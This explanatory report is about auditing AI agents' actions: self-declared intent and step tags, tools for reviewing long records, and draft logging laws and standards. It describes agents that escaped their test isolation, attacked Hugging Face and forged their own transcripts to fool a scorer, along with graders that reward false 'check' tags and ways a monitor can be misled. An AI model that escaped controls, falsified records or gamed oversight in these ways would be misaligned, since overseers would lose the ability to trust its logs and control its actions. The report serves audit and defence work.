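None of the levels prevents the agent from making a false declaration before it acts. Suppose the document agent declares the goal "send the project summary to the client" and gives INSTRUCTION as its basis, but addresses the email to a competitor. The enforcer signs and logs the declaration before the email goes out, as the draft requires. If the action string is only "mail:send", the comparison reports a match because the string doesn't include the recipient. The record then contains a false statement of intent with a valid signature, a correct timestamp and a successful verification.

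Sato acknowledges that the declaration "records the agent's declared intent; it does not verify it", but argues that an agent which acts against its declaration leaves an inconsistency for an auditor to find. This is fair, since the mail gateway's log would contain the competitor's address. But Sato also says that the comparison detects such inconsistencies automatically, and in this case it wouldn't, so someone would have to check the declared goal against the gateway's log. The agent must also use the same action string in its declaration and its request for permission, so the comparison mostly tests whether the enforcer ran what it had permitted.

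The draft's introduction to the problem adds that reconstructed intent is rebuttable while "committed intent is not". If the log is sound, nobody can rebut that the agent made this declaration at this time, but the declaration may still be false.

Version 05 also checks the declared confidence levels. The enforcer issues a warning if, over ten or more declarations, more than 40 per cent of an agent's high-confidence requests are refused or referred to a person for a decision. This would catch an agent that keeps expressing confidence in forbidden actions. However, the check compares confidence with the policy's decisions, not with results, so an agent that confidently sends wrong delivery dates in permitted emails would appear well calibrated.

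### Which tags a program can check

Each tag in the bug-fix run implies something about files, tests or reasons, and a program can check some of these implications much better than others.

| What the tag implies | What a program can compare | How far this settles it |
|---|---|---|
| "Explore" or "prepare": the step changed nothing. | Files and network traffic before and after the step | Fully, for everything that the monitor covers |
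| "Change": the step altered something. | The same evidence | Fully, within the same limits |
| "Check": the step examined an earlier change. | The order of steps, and which code the tests ran | Partly |
| "Prepare": the agent was fetching what a change needed. | Earlier steps that mention the change | Only whether the agent had mentioned the change |
| The agent's reason for the step | Nothing outside the model's own account | Not at all |

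The easiest tagging error to detect is a step tagged "explore" that changed a file. The monitor hashes every project file before and after the step. If the command that opened report.py had also changed it, the hashes would differ and the tag would be wrong, whatever the agent had meant to do. The monitor also has to watch the network, because a web request can send the firm's data out in its URL without changing any local file.

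The order of steps is also easy to check. The agent's first test run came before any edit, so a program could have rejected the "check" tag that the fixed rule gave that step and required a different one.

A step tagged "test" that tested nothing relevant is harder to catch. A program can confirm from the log that the agent ran all 12 tests after editing report.py and invoices.py. A coverage tool, which lists the lines of code that ran during the tests, would show that no line of invoices.py ran, so the tests can't count as a check of that edit. For report.py, the tool would show that the edited line ran, but not whether a test would have failed if the line had been wrong.

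The program can also undo each edit in a copy of the project and run the tests again. One of the 12 tests fails without the edit to report.py, as it did at the start of the run, so the tests do respond to that edit. All 12 still pass when the edit to invoices.py is undone, so their result isn't evidence about that edit. This check still doesn't establish that the fix is right, because whoever wrote the failing test may have misunderstood what the monthly report should include.

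Such checks can't determine an agent's purpose. The agent's second look at report.py left the same files and the same log entry whether it was checking its edit or preparing the next one. The annotator chose the tag "check" by following a rule that keeps tags consistent, so the tag isn't evidence of which one the agent was doing.

A failed check is therefore more informative than a passed one, because differing hashes show that the "explore" tag is wrong. If the hashes match, the tag has passed one test, but we know no more than before about why the agent read the file.

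A firm can often avoid the problem by writing its policies in terms of effects. A rule such as "The agent may open the cost file only to check figures" depends on the agent's purpose, so the only evidence of compliance is a self-tag. The rule "No figure from the cost file may appear in an external email" achieves most of the same aim, and a program can check it by comparing the file with the emails. The program would miss figures that the agent had rounded or converted, but the auditor would at least have evidence other than the tag.

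### An earlier debate about agents' messages

Computer scientists had a similar argument in the 1990s, when "agents" were programs that negotiated and shared tasks with each other without language models. Designers gave these programs shared languages with fixed message types, such as "inform" and "request". The standards body FIPA defined the types by what the sender believed and intended. An agent was supposed to send "inform" only if it believed the content and intended the receiver to believe it too.

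Munindar Singh (1998), in *Agent Communication Languages*, objected that nobody can observe a program's beliefs from outside. If one agent told another that an order had shipped when it hadn't, an observer could see that the message was false, but not whether the sender had broken the standard, because the sender might have believed it. Singh proposed defining messages by the public commitments they create. For example, if an agent promises to deliver by Friday, anyone can check on Saturday whether it kept that commitment.

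Michael Wooldridge (1998), in *Verifiable Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, asked what it would take to establish that an agent had followed such a standard when it sent a message. Even someone with the agent's full program would need a systematic way to work out from it what the agent believed, and nobody had one that worked for arbitrary programs. So if a standard used beliefs in its definitions, nobody could test in practice whether an agent conformed to it.

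The same difficulty applies to language models, whose developers have complete access to the program but still can't reliably read a belief or an intention from it. Sato's draft contains both kinds of definition. The requested action is public, so a program can compare it with what happened. An agent uses INFERENCE to declare that it judged the action to be right, and this is the kind of definition Singh and Wooldridge objected to.

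A firm could follow Singh's advice and treat each tag as a commitment. Tagging a step "explore" would commit the agent to changing nothing in that step. Tagging a step "check" would commit it to naming the change being checked and the result that would count as a failure. An auditor would then need no theory of what the agent was thinking to show that it had broken a commitment.

This gives up part of what made tags attractive. When the client complained about the cost estimates, the auditor wanted to know why the agent had opened the cost file, and a commitment not to change anything doesn't explain that. The agent can still write a reason next to the tag, and the auditor can treat that reason as a lead rather than a finding.

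### Whether rewards would teach false tags

If a developer trains an agent with a grader that gives higher scores to runs containing more checks, the agent can raise its score by testing its work more often or by tagging more of its steps as "check". Adding tags is less work, and a grader that reads only the tags would score both the same way.

Yang and colleagues describe two cases in which training produced this kind of reassurance. In Qwen-AgentWorld, a model that predicts what an agent's tools will return learned to add assurances of success to its predictions, which raised the judge's scores without making the predictions more accurate. In SALMON, an assistant began adding statements that its answers were helpful or perfect, and the developers responded with a principle against judging its own performance. Neither case involved step tags, but a "check" tag is the same sort of reassurance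 and is as easy to produce.

The Intent Declaration Primitive could create a similar incentive without any training. When the enforcer refuses an action, it must return guidance on which declared fields the agent could have changed to get approval. In Sato's example, the guidance includes a required confidence level of 0.75 or above. An agent that had declared 0.6 could declare 0.8 on its next attempt with no new reason to be more confident. Training a model on the successful runs would then reward the higher number. The draft does forbid guidance that reveals policy thresholds, though its own example seems to do so, and it forbids granting extra privileges on declared confidence alone.

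In its confession experiment, OpenAI rewarded honesty separately from the task. To test the effect of a poor grader, the researchers used a weak model to score both the answers and the confessions. The model being trained learned to exploit the weak grader in its answers, which got worse when judged by a stronger evaluator. But its confessions became more accurate, and by the end it admitted nearly all of its violations. Apparently, the easiest way to score well on the confession was to admit to gaming the answer's score.

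This encouraging result may not carry over to tags. OpenAI suggests that confessions work because a truthful account backed by evidence is usually easier to produce than a coherent false one. An agent can write "check" as easily as "explore", because a one-word tag contains no account to keep consistent. Requiring the agent to name the change it is checking and the result it expects would make lying somewhat harder. Confessions also come after the answer, whereas a tag is most useful before the action. A harness could hold the tool call, ask for the tag as a separate output with its own reward, store it, and then run the call. OpenAI's experiment didn't test this arrangement.

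Another possible answer is to reward only what a program can verify. The agent would lose reward for an "explore" step that changed a file, and gain nothing for stating a purpose. It would then have an incentive to game the checks. For example, it might learn to write tests that run the edited line but accept any result, which would satisfy a coverage tool. Undoing the edit and rerunning the tests would expose most of these, but would require a second test run for every edit.

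The most cautious course is to keep tags out of training, so that the agent gains nothing from writing a reassuring one. The harness would then have to strip the tags before grading, because a grader that reads the full record of a run may score it higher for reassuring tags. Researchers have similarly hesitated to train directly on written reasoning, for fear of making it less informative. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* notes that OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called written reasoning a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor agents.

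Some graders are also easier to fool than others. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment in which a fixed persuasive text, with no information about the task, beat a GPT-4 model's answers less than 1 per cent of the time, although more structured attacks did better. A developer can test a grader by giving it the same run twice, once with the agent's tags and once with some "explore" tags changed to "check". If the second version scores higher, the grader is rewarding the tags, and training with it would probably teach the agent to write more "check" tags.

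## Reviewing a long record

An auditor can read all eight steps of the bug-fix run in a few minutes and check any tag that seems odd. Some records are far too long to review this way. In July 2026, during cybersecurity tests at OpenAI, agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. Investigators at both companies then had to work out what the agents had done.

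### What the investigators had to read

Hugging Face later published a technical timeline. In a passage quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the company says it recovered about 17,600 attacker actions from 9 to 13 July and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. It reconstructed the actions from the agent's logs on a sandbox, an isolated environment for running code. The daily totals in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* vary widely, with 1,135 actions on 10 July and 7,677 the next day.

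OpenAI had much more material. It let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spend six days at its offices examining the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had improvised in a shared software store. OpenAI had meant to isolate these agents from each other. About 700 of them joined the attack.

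| Record | Amount | Known gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox logs, used by Hugging Face | About 17,600 actions | Anything Hugging Face couldn't recover |
| Message board, copied by OpenAI | 1.2 million entries, which made up the 70,000 messages and files | Messages that agents sent in other ways |
| Transcripts of individual agents, from OpenAI | About 1,300, many of them millions of tokens long | Almost a tenth of the agents' activity on the board, and the times of individual actions |

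Some evidence was lost before anyone knew it would matter. When OpenAI replaced the software store on 6 July after an outage, the replacement erased the messages agents had left there. Resets of the agents' computing environments also wiped parts of the transcripts. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it. Wijk and colleagues found no agent that had managed to delete or edit a message, but they couldn't rule it out.

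The agents had also tampered with some of the transcripts. They wrongly believed that an automatic scorer would read the transcripts and disqualify them for cheating on their test. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, an agent had made the transcript show one command while a different one ran. The cases the investigators found were small and obvious. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". The investigators could have missed subtler cases, since readers often fail to notice altered records.

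### How they put the events back together

The investigators first had to find out how much relevant activity was missing from the transcripts. OpenAI initially selected about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address. To test this selection, Wijk and colleagues took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and they could trace only three to a transcript in the set. OpenAI found six of the 15 in a more detailed search, and later estimated that the set held roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity.

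OpenAI then supplied a larger set, selected with a simple search for the message board's name. Wijk and colleagues repeated the test with 100 new messages. They found the exact action that wrote 93 of them, identified the likely agent behind six more, and couldn't trace the last one. They concluded that the agents in the set had produced well over 95 per cent of the board's activity. With one miss in 100, the true gap could be nearly 5 per cent, so "well over" may be slightly generous, but the larger set clearly improved on the first.

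The transcripts gave only rough start and end times, so the investigators also had to estimate when the actions in between happened. They looked for moments when an agent had seen the real time, for example by running a command that prints the date, and spread the other actions evenly between those moments. If an agent saw the time at 14:00 and again 60 entries later at 15:00, they would estimate 14:30 for the thirtieth entry. This method is inaccurate when one action takes much longer than the rest. OpenAI retrieved the exact times of 20 tool calls to help test it, and most of the estimates were accurate.

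The two investigations disagree about why the agents attacked. Hugging Face inferred that they wanted to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning and messages, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, because many were already confident that their task had no solution. The second account rests on better evidence, although that evidence is partly what the agents wrote about themselves. An auditor with only the sandbox logs could have described the attack in detail and still misunderstood its purpose.

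The investigators also don't know why a large group of agents stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July. When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it was still assessing whether the agents had reached customers' or partners' data. In an update on 29 July, OpenAI (2026) said that outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, were helping to validate its understanding of what the models had done.

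### Following a claim back to its evidence

Wijk and colleagues made sense of the board by tracing messages back to the actions that had produced them. A reviewer of an ordinary run could similarly check the agent's final report by looking for the steps that support each claim. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a program that draws these connections as a graph.

LEDGER runs beside a coding agent and copies its messages, tool calls and results. It links related entries, such as a command and its output, into one item, then groups the items into phases. Each phase gets one of six tags: context, plan, inspect, execute, validate or claim. Files, patches, tables and plots are separate items, so a reviewer can open them directly.

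Labelled arrows connect the items. For example, "produces" links an action to a file it created, "checked_by" links a change to a later test, and "supports" links evidence to a claim. A reviewer starts from the claim, follows the arrows backwards, and opens the original entries wherever something looks doubtful.

In one of the paper's two case studies, an agent added a function to NetworkX, a software library for analysing networks, and the function passed its tests. The agent then looked at how similar functions handled missing items, added a safeguard and a test for it, and ran the tests again. Its final message reported one passing run. The graph showed that the first run tested the main function and the later test covered the safeguard, so a reviewer could see what each check was evidence for.

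In the invented bug-fix run, the agent reported that it had fixed the bug and that all tests passed, but nothing had checked its edit to invoices.py. A correct graph would have no "checked_by" arrow from that edit, so a reviewer could find the gap without reading the whole run. LEDGER might add the arrow by mistake, though, because a language model draws the arrows from the text of the record. The test output shows only that 12 tests passed, and the model could easily link both edits to that result. The coverage tool described earlier would be a more reliable source for the arrow.

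Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the model-built part of the graph can be incomplete, unstable or wrong, so they keep the original entries visible. They didn't measure how often the arrows are right or test whether the graph helps people find mistakes. They propose running the program several times on one record to see whether it produces the same graph. This would be a good start, but it wouldn't detect an error the program makes every time.

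### Picking out the pages behind an answer

A related tool, described in *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026), has had more testing. It works with agents that look things up on the web. A language model uses the question, the answer and the record of the run to select the pages the agent relied on. HANSEL then reopens those pages with the agent's search terms and filters in place, and highlights the relevant parts. If the agent searched for flats in the wrong town, the user can see the mistake and correct the search on the same page.

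Before testing the program, the researchers labelled each step of 96 runs by hand, according to whether a reviewer would need it to verify the answer. A reviewer would need only 297 of the 1,177 steps, about 25 per cent. The rest were mostly steps such as failed attempts, abandoned searches and scrolling. Two people labelled every step, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.80.

HANSEL reduced the 497 pages in these runs to 227. The researchers had marked 80.2 per cent of the selected pages as evidence, and HANSEL found 86.3 per cent of all the pages they had marked. It missed about 29 pages that a reviewer would have needed. Some of the passages it chose to highlight weren't on the page, because the model had confused its own reasoning with the page's content.

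Fourteen people then checked eight answers each, four of which were wrong. Each person used HANSEL for half the tasks and an ordinary chat interface, with the agent's answer and links to its sources, for the other half. Both interfaces also showed the full list of steps. Participants had five minutes per task to submit the correct answer.

| Result | HANSEL | Ordinary interface |
|---|---|---|
| Average time, when the person got the answer right | 130.4 seconds | 167.7 seconds |
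| Correct answers submitted, all tasks | 82.1% | 75.0% |
| Correct answers submitted, when the agent was wrong | 67.9% | 60.7% |
| Average confidence, out of 7 | 6.05 | 4.82 |

The time saving was statistically significant, but the difference in accuracy wasn't. When the agent was wrong, participants submitted 19 correct answers out of 28 with HANSEL, compared with 17 without it. They were much more confident with HANSEL, but still failed to submit the right answer in almost a third of the cases where the agent was wrong. Zhang and colleagues noticed that some participants checked only that the agent had taken the expected actions, then accepted its answer. A researcher was watching, so people may be less careful at home.

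The selection is a bigger problem for an auditor. HANSEL selects steps that support the answer, and evidence of misconduct may have nothing to do with the answer. If the document agent had emailed a competitor while working, that email would have contributed nothing to the summary, and a tool like HANSEL would probably leave it out. HANSEL also discards failed attempts, which may be exactly what an auditor wants to see. An auditor could use it to check whether an answer was correct, but would need another way to select steps when checking whether the agent's actions were permitted.

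### Reading the changes and sampling the rest

Step tags offer that other way, because an auditor can read every step that changed something, whether or not it helped the task. Suppose a record has 17,600 actions, the number that Hugging Face recovered, and the auditor spends one minute on each. The speed is an assumption, but Zhang and colleagues took about 20 hours to label their 1,177 steps, which is also about a minute per step. Reading everything would take

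17,600 ÷ 60 ≈ 293 hours

or more than seven working weeks. Suppose also that 3 per cent of the actions have a tag saying that they changed something outside the agent. This is another assumption, and the share could be much higher for an agent that edits files all day. The auditor would then have 528 actions to read, which takes 8.8 hours.

| What the auditor reads, at one minute per item | Items | Hours |
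|---|---|---|
| Every action | 17,600 | 293 |
| One summary for each of Hugging Face's clusters | 6,280 | 105 |
| A quarter of the actions, roughly the share of evidence steps in the HANSEL runs | 4,400 | 73 |
| Only actions tagged as changes | 528 | 8.8 |
| Actions tagged as changes, plus 299 others chosen at random | 827 | 13.8 |

The 8.8 hours are enough only if the tags are right. If an agent emails a competitor and tags the step "explore", the email is among the 17,072 actions the auditor skips. Tags from a program are safer than the agent's own but can also be wrong, so the auditor needs to check a random sample of the skipped actions.

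If 1 per cent of the skipped steps are mistagged, each random pick has a 99 per cent chance of being a correctly tagged step. The chance that n picks include at least one mistagged step is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

For this to reach 95 per cent, n must be at least ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 = 298.1, so the auditor needs 299 steps, or about five more hours. The formula allows the same step to come up twice, which makes almost no difference with 17,072 steps to choose from.

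The calculation assumes that every skipped step has the same chance of selection, so the auditor can't just read the first 299 steps or the 299 shortest. It also assumes that the auditor recognises every mistagged step they read. If they notice only half, they need to read 598 steps for the same assurance. The sample includes only recorded steps, so the auditor can't use it to detect an email that the harness never logged.

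Even when all these assumptions hold, sampling can reveal that an agent often uses the wrong tag, but it is unlikely to find a single hidden email. A clean sample of 299 steps suggests that fewer than 1 per cent of the 17,072 skipped steps are mistagged, but that could still be as many as 170 steps. If only one is mistagged, the chance that the sample includes it is 299 ÷ 17,072, or 1.8 per cent. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding it, the auditor would have to read 95 per cent of the skipped steps, which would take about 270 hours.

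Faults can also be concentrated in one agent. Suppose the skipped steps come from 100 agents that did equal amounts of work, and one agent mistagged everything while the other 99 made no mistakes. The overall rate is still 1 per cent, and 299 steps drawn from the whole record would have the usual 95 per cent chance of including a fault. But an auditor might prefer to choose ten agents at random and read 30 steps from each, because steps are easier to follow in context. That takes almost the same time but has only a 10 per cent chance of including the bad agent.

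A fault can also be common in one part of the record and rare overall. If 1 per cent of the actions on 10 July were mistagged and none on the other days, the whole record would contain about 11 mistagged steps, and a sample of 299 would have about a 17 per cent chance of including any of them. An auditor who has reason to worry about a particular day, agent or tool should draw a separate sample from it. Some steps are also worth reading whatever their tag, such as blocked calls and the first contact with a new outside address.

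Reviewers can detect a larger problem with a smaller sample. Wijk and colleagues needed only 15 relevant messages to see that their first set of transcripts was missing most of the activity. A keyword search had selected those transcripts because they looked important, and only a random sample could show how much the search had left out.

### Letting models do the reading

Both investigations used language models for most of the reading. According to SecurityBrief UK, Hugging Face ran analysis agents over more than 17,000 recorded events to rebuild the timeline, identify the credentials the attackers had touched and separate real damage from decoys. Wijk and colleagues used agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol to search the full set of transcripts for 12 types of behaviour, such as attempts to delete messages or deceive people. These agents often worked in large groups in which one agent directed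 others.

Having people read all the transcripts would have been impractical. If a token is about three quarters of a word, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to read a transcript of one million tokens, and many of the 1,300 transcripts were longer. The investigators estimate that they used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. That is about $300 per transcript, including repeated searches and all their other analysis. This would be expensive for a small firm, but far less than paying people to read the same material.

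The analysis agents' output became another long record to review, at well over a thousand pages. It was often hard to understand and didn't always highlight the most important findings. The investigators didn't have time to read and use much of the analysis from three of the 12 searches. Their published report has 91 pages and OpenAI's has 37, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

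The analysis agents also made mistakes, some of which the investigators didn't notice for some time. One agent missed a large amount of data when it drew a chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Wijk and colleagues expect other errors remain, and think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of those they found.

The reviewing model could also be too lenient. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a harmless-looking description. The analysis agent's report did not make clear that the proposal was malicious and deceptive. A second analysis agent, asked to look again, suggested that the first may have overstated the problem, because other agents on the board had approved the change. This is a serious error for an auditor, since the other agents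 had no authority to approve anything.

The investigators' results depended heavily on how they worded each search. An early search for deception missed the false tool calls, which they found through follow-up work and a later search specifically for tampering. From that later search, they estimated that at least 20 per cent of agents had a clear interest in tampering, while earlier searches with looser criteria gave about 50 per cent. A reviewer who reports such a figure needs to keep the exact instructions given to the model, as with any other tag.

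The review also arguably had a conflict of interest, because about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that reviewed the transcripts. The investigators saw no sign that it lied in its analysis, but weren't confident that they would have noticed. A different model would have been safer, though it might share some of the same blind spots.

Models can also read records as they come in. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) claims that guardrails the company uses in its products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. But according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the same report says OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. More automatic warnings will help only if somebody has time to follow them up.

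A firm that uses a model to review its agents should require the model to cite the exact entry behind each finding, so that a person can read and judge that entry. This catches false alarms and invented findings, but not problems the model missed. To look for those, the auditor can draw a random sample of the steps the model marked as harmless and read them without seeing the model's comments. The arithmetic for this sample is the same as for tags.

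## What laws and standards require to be recorded

Reviewers can't sample steps that a firm never recorded or has already deleted. The EU's AI Act will soon require some firms to record their systems' actions and keep the logs, and several standards bodies are drafting more detailed rules. Even a firm that followed all of these rules might not be able to settle the client's complaint about the cost estimates.

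### The EU AI Act

Under Article 12 of the EU AI Act, every high-risk AI system must be able to log events automatically for as long as it exists. The events to record are those relevant to three purposes: identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, helping the provider monitor the system after its release, and helping the deployer monitor its operation. The provider is the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it.

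The EU AI Act lists minimum log fields only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in camera footage against a database. According to *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.12*, a summary by the compliance company The Art of Service, these fields are the period of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified it. An agent that ranks job applicants is also high-risk but has no such list. Its provider could log every tool call with its arguments, or write one line per applicant, and argue that either gives a level of traceability appropriate to the system's purpose.

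Articles 19 and 26 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, require the provider and the deployer of a high-risk system to each keep the automatic logs under their control. They must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. If an employer rents an agent that ranks job applicants and the vendor hosts the logs, the employer may have few logs to keep. A rejected applicant who complains after eight months may find that both companies have lawfully deleted their logs.

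Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively. They must be able to understand its limitations, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or override its output, and stop it. They generally don't have to approve each action. Biometric identification is again the exception, because two people normally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A log can show that these two people clicked "confirm", but, as *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* points out, it can't show that an overseer understood the system's limitations or was alert to automation bias.

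None of these duties applies yet. The EU postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, published in the Official Journal on 24 July. The deadline for high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the deadline for AI in products covered by Annex I moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, a copy of the amended timetable, shows that the delay covers all but one paragraph of Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Those sections contain Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26.

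Many agents will remain outside these duties even then. The National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples of Annex III uses, while Annex I covers products such as medical devices and machinery. An agent that summarises project files and emails them to clients fits neither description, and a coding agent ordinarily wouldn't either, so Article 12 would not require their owners to keep logs.

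According to Modulos, a vendor of compliance software, a high-risk system already on the market before the new dates is exempt from the obligations until its design changes significantly. If a public authority uses the system, it must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A company could therefore put a recruitment agent on sale in November 2027 and avoid the logging duty as long as it left the design largely unchanged. Keeping the design unchanged may be hard with agents, since developers often replace the underlying model, but the company could dispute whether a new model is a significant design change.

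### Two logging standards close to adoption

Unlike a law, which binds everyone it covers, a standard normally binds only those who have agreed to follow it, for example in a contract. However, once the European Commission has listed a European standard in the Official Journal as covering a requirement of the AI Act, a provider who follows the standard is legally presumed to meet that requirement.

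The AI Act's logging article is short, so a standard could supply much of the missing detail. National standards bodies began voting on the final draft of ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, on 28 August 2026 (ISO stage 50.20). Such votes usually take eight weeks, so this one should end in late October. The European counterpart, the draft standard prEN 18229-1, had the status "Under Approval" on 29 September.

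*Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, the source of these details, was written without access to either text, so it leaves both out of its comparison of current guidance. Neither draft had been adopted as a standard at that point. A firm designing its logs this autumn should leave room for extra fields, and a vendor that already advertises "ISO 24970 compliance" can only mean compliance with a draft.

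### What the AIMS draft asks for

The most detailed rules for agents come from the IETF, the internet standards body. Anyone can submit an individual draft, which expires after six months unless someone updates or replaces it. A working-group draft is one that an IETF group has agreed to develop, although the group can still rewrite it. A "MUST" in either kind of draft applies only to software that claims to follow the draft.

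The IETF working group on software identity recently adopted the July draft on OAuth for agents by Kasselman and colleagues, under the name AI Identity Management System (AIMS). At a July meeting before the adoption, several people supported adopting the draft and one objected that it conflated definitions, according to the minutes.

The July text, *AI-Auth* (2026) for short, requires a deployment to produce durable, tamper-evident audit logs with at least seven fields. The table shows these fields for tx-19, the March email that complied with the firm's policy. The last two entries are invented.

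| Minimum field | Entry for tx-19 |
|---|---|
| Authenticated agent identifier | The document agent |
| Person or system it acts for | Alvarez |
| Resource or tool | Mail service |
| Action requested, and authorisation decision | Send email; allowed |
| Time and correlation identifier | 4 March, 10:02:14; tx-19 |
| Risk state that influenced the decision | Normal |
| Any revocation or other remedial step, and its cause | None |

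This entry would meet the minimum, but it lacks the recipient and the attachment's hash, which the firm's policy depends on. It would look the same if the agent had sent the message to a newspaper. The required logs cover authorisation decisions and later remedial steps but not the result of the action, so an auditor couldn't tell whether the email arrived.

The draft also has a broader requirement that deployments be able to reconstruct an agent's behaviour after it has run. The seven fields aren't enough for this, so a developer who took the requirement seriously would also log arguments and results, but one in a hurry will probably just copy the list. The draft recommends a complete chain of intermediate calls and resulting actions, but only with the weaker word "SHOULD".

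The draft is stricter about approval, since it doesn't accept a confirmation without a grant. But its minimum fields don't include the grant's identifier, so the auditor would have to find the grant through the correlation identifier, which works only if the server logged the same one.

"Tamper-evident" is also open to interpretation, because the draft specifies neither a method nor who should hold the keys. A harness that chains and signs its own log could claim to comply. The draft lets each deployment set its own compliance criteria and decide in its security policy how long to keep the log.

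An individual draft that builds on AIMS addresses part of the problem with arguments. According to its abstract on the IETF site, it ties each authorisation to the request approved before dispatch, and a paired "Closure Record" ties that authorisation to a digest (hash) of the request that was sent. If somebody changed the recipient between approval and dispatch, the digests would no longer match. An auditor couldn't read the recipient from a digest, so the firm would also have to keep the request or get the address from the mail gateway.

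### Records from several writers

AIMS doesn't require anyone other than the deployment to keep a record. Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, propose that the user's system, the agent and the outside service each write their own. Their individual draft expires on 19 November unless they renew it. It defines four types of record:

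- **Interaction records** contain prompts, replies, approvals and refusals.
- **Action records** describe what happened at the point where an action took effect.
- **Delegation records** show who passed which permission to whom, and under what limits.
- **Authorisation transition records** show each change in what an agent may do, such as an approval, a revocation or an expiry.

All the records of a run share an identifier, and each can point to the event that led to it. An auditor could follow the document agent's email back to the employee's instruction, then replay the permission changes to see what the agent was allowed to do at 16:12.

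The draft's sample records show, apparently by accident, how useful this could be. In one, an agent adds an event to a user's calendar at 10:00, and the entry lists permission to write to the calendar. But in another record from the same run, the user approves that permission at 10:02, and until then the agent could only read the calendar. In a third, the agent gives a second agent permission to send email at 10:01, although none of the samples shows that the first agent had this permission. These are presumably drafting slips, since the samples are only illustrations with placeholder fields. In a real log, an auditor would want to know why the agent acted two minutes before the approval. The sample for the calendar event also lacks arguments, such as the event's date and invitees.

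Two optional mechanisms protect the records. Attestation provides evidence of which software produced a record and how that software was configured. A transparency log is an append-only list that issues a receipt for each record, which makes it hard to deny later that the record existed in that form. Neither would reveal an email that nobody recorded. The draft also lets an agent's host process record that agent's actions if it registers the records with such a log. This protects the records from later changes, but it doesn't add a second party that records the agent's actions.

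Kuehlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their design can't help if a service refuses to record what happened, or if all the parties collude. They have proposed an IETF working group on auditing, whose draft charter appears in an email exchange with Sweeney (2026). The group would define formats for audit data but no audit policies or compliance frameworks, so each firm would still have to decide what its records need to prove. Sweeney, an engineer at a company that manages credentials for agents, replied that the plan suits services that use OAuth. But an agent shopping for a consumer will often use websites that rely only on a login cookie, and a retailer might not notice that the customer had delegated the purchase to an agent.

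### NIST and OWASP

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* describes two relevant drafts that NIST, the US standards institute, published for comment in the summer of 2026. NIST AI 300-1 offers templates for documenting AI models and datasets but leaves entire systems to future work. An agent's approval step belongs to the system around the model, so the templates have no field for it. One of the paper's researchers suggested in a comment that NIST add a question about what decides whether an action the model proposes takes effect. NIST AI 200-2 covers how to evaluate AI systems and warns that benchmarks often measure proxies. The drafts could help an auditor establish which model a firm used or how it was tested, but neither specifies which records to keep from a run.

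OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes security advice, released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. In the entry on tool misuse, OWASP advises firms to log the arguments that determine a call's effect, which the AIMS minimum leaves out. The advice isn't binding, but a firm could adopt it in an afternoon by adding the recipient and attachment to its log format.

Other parts of OWASP's guidance are harder to turn into an automatic check. The same paper reports a test of five rules that cite the guidance and look for agents with more permissions than their tasks need. On 1,187 agent configurations, the combined rules had an F1 score of 0.654, compared with 0.601 for flagging every configuration. On two of the six sources, flagging every configuration did slightly better than the rules. A buyer therefore can't conclude much from a vendor's statement that it "checks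 against OWASP guidance".

### What the texts leave out

The table compares the law with the two IETF drafts that deal most directly with audit records.

| | EU AI Act | AIMS | Auditing architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of text | Law | Working-group draft | Individual draft |
| Action arguments | Not specified | Not among the minimum fields | Absent from the sample action record |
| Independent record | Not required | Not required | Services write their own records, but an agent's host may record for the agent |
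| Completeness | Recording of relevant events, with no test for gaps | Enough to reconstruct behaviour, with no test for gaps | Auditors can compare several writers' records |
| Approval | People must be able to intervene; two confirm biometric matches | A confirmation must be tied to a grant | Separate records of approvals and changes in permission |
| Step function | Not required | Not required | Not required |
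| Retention | At least six months | Set by the deployment | Left to later guidance |

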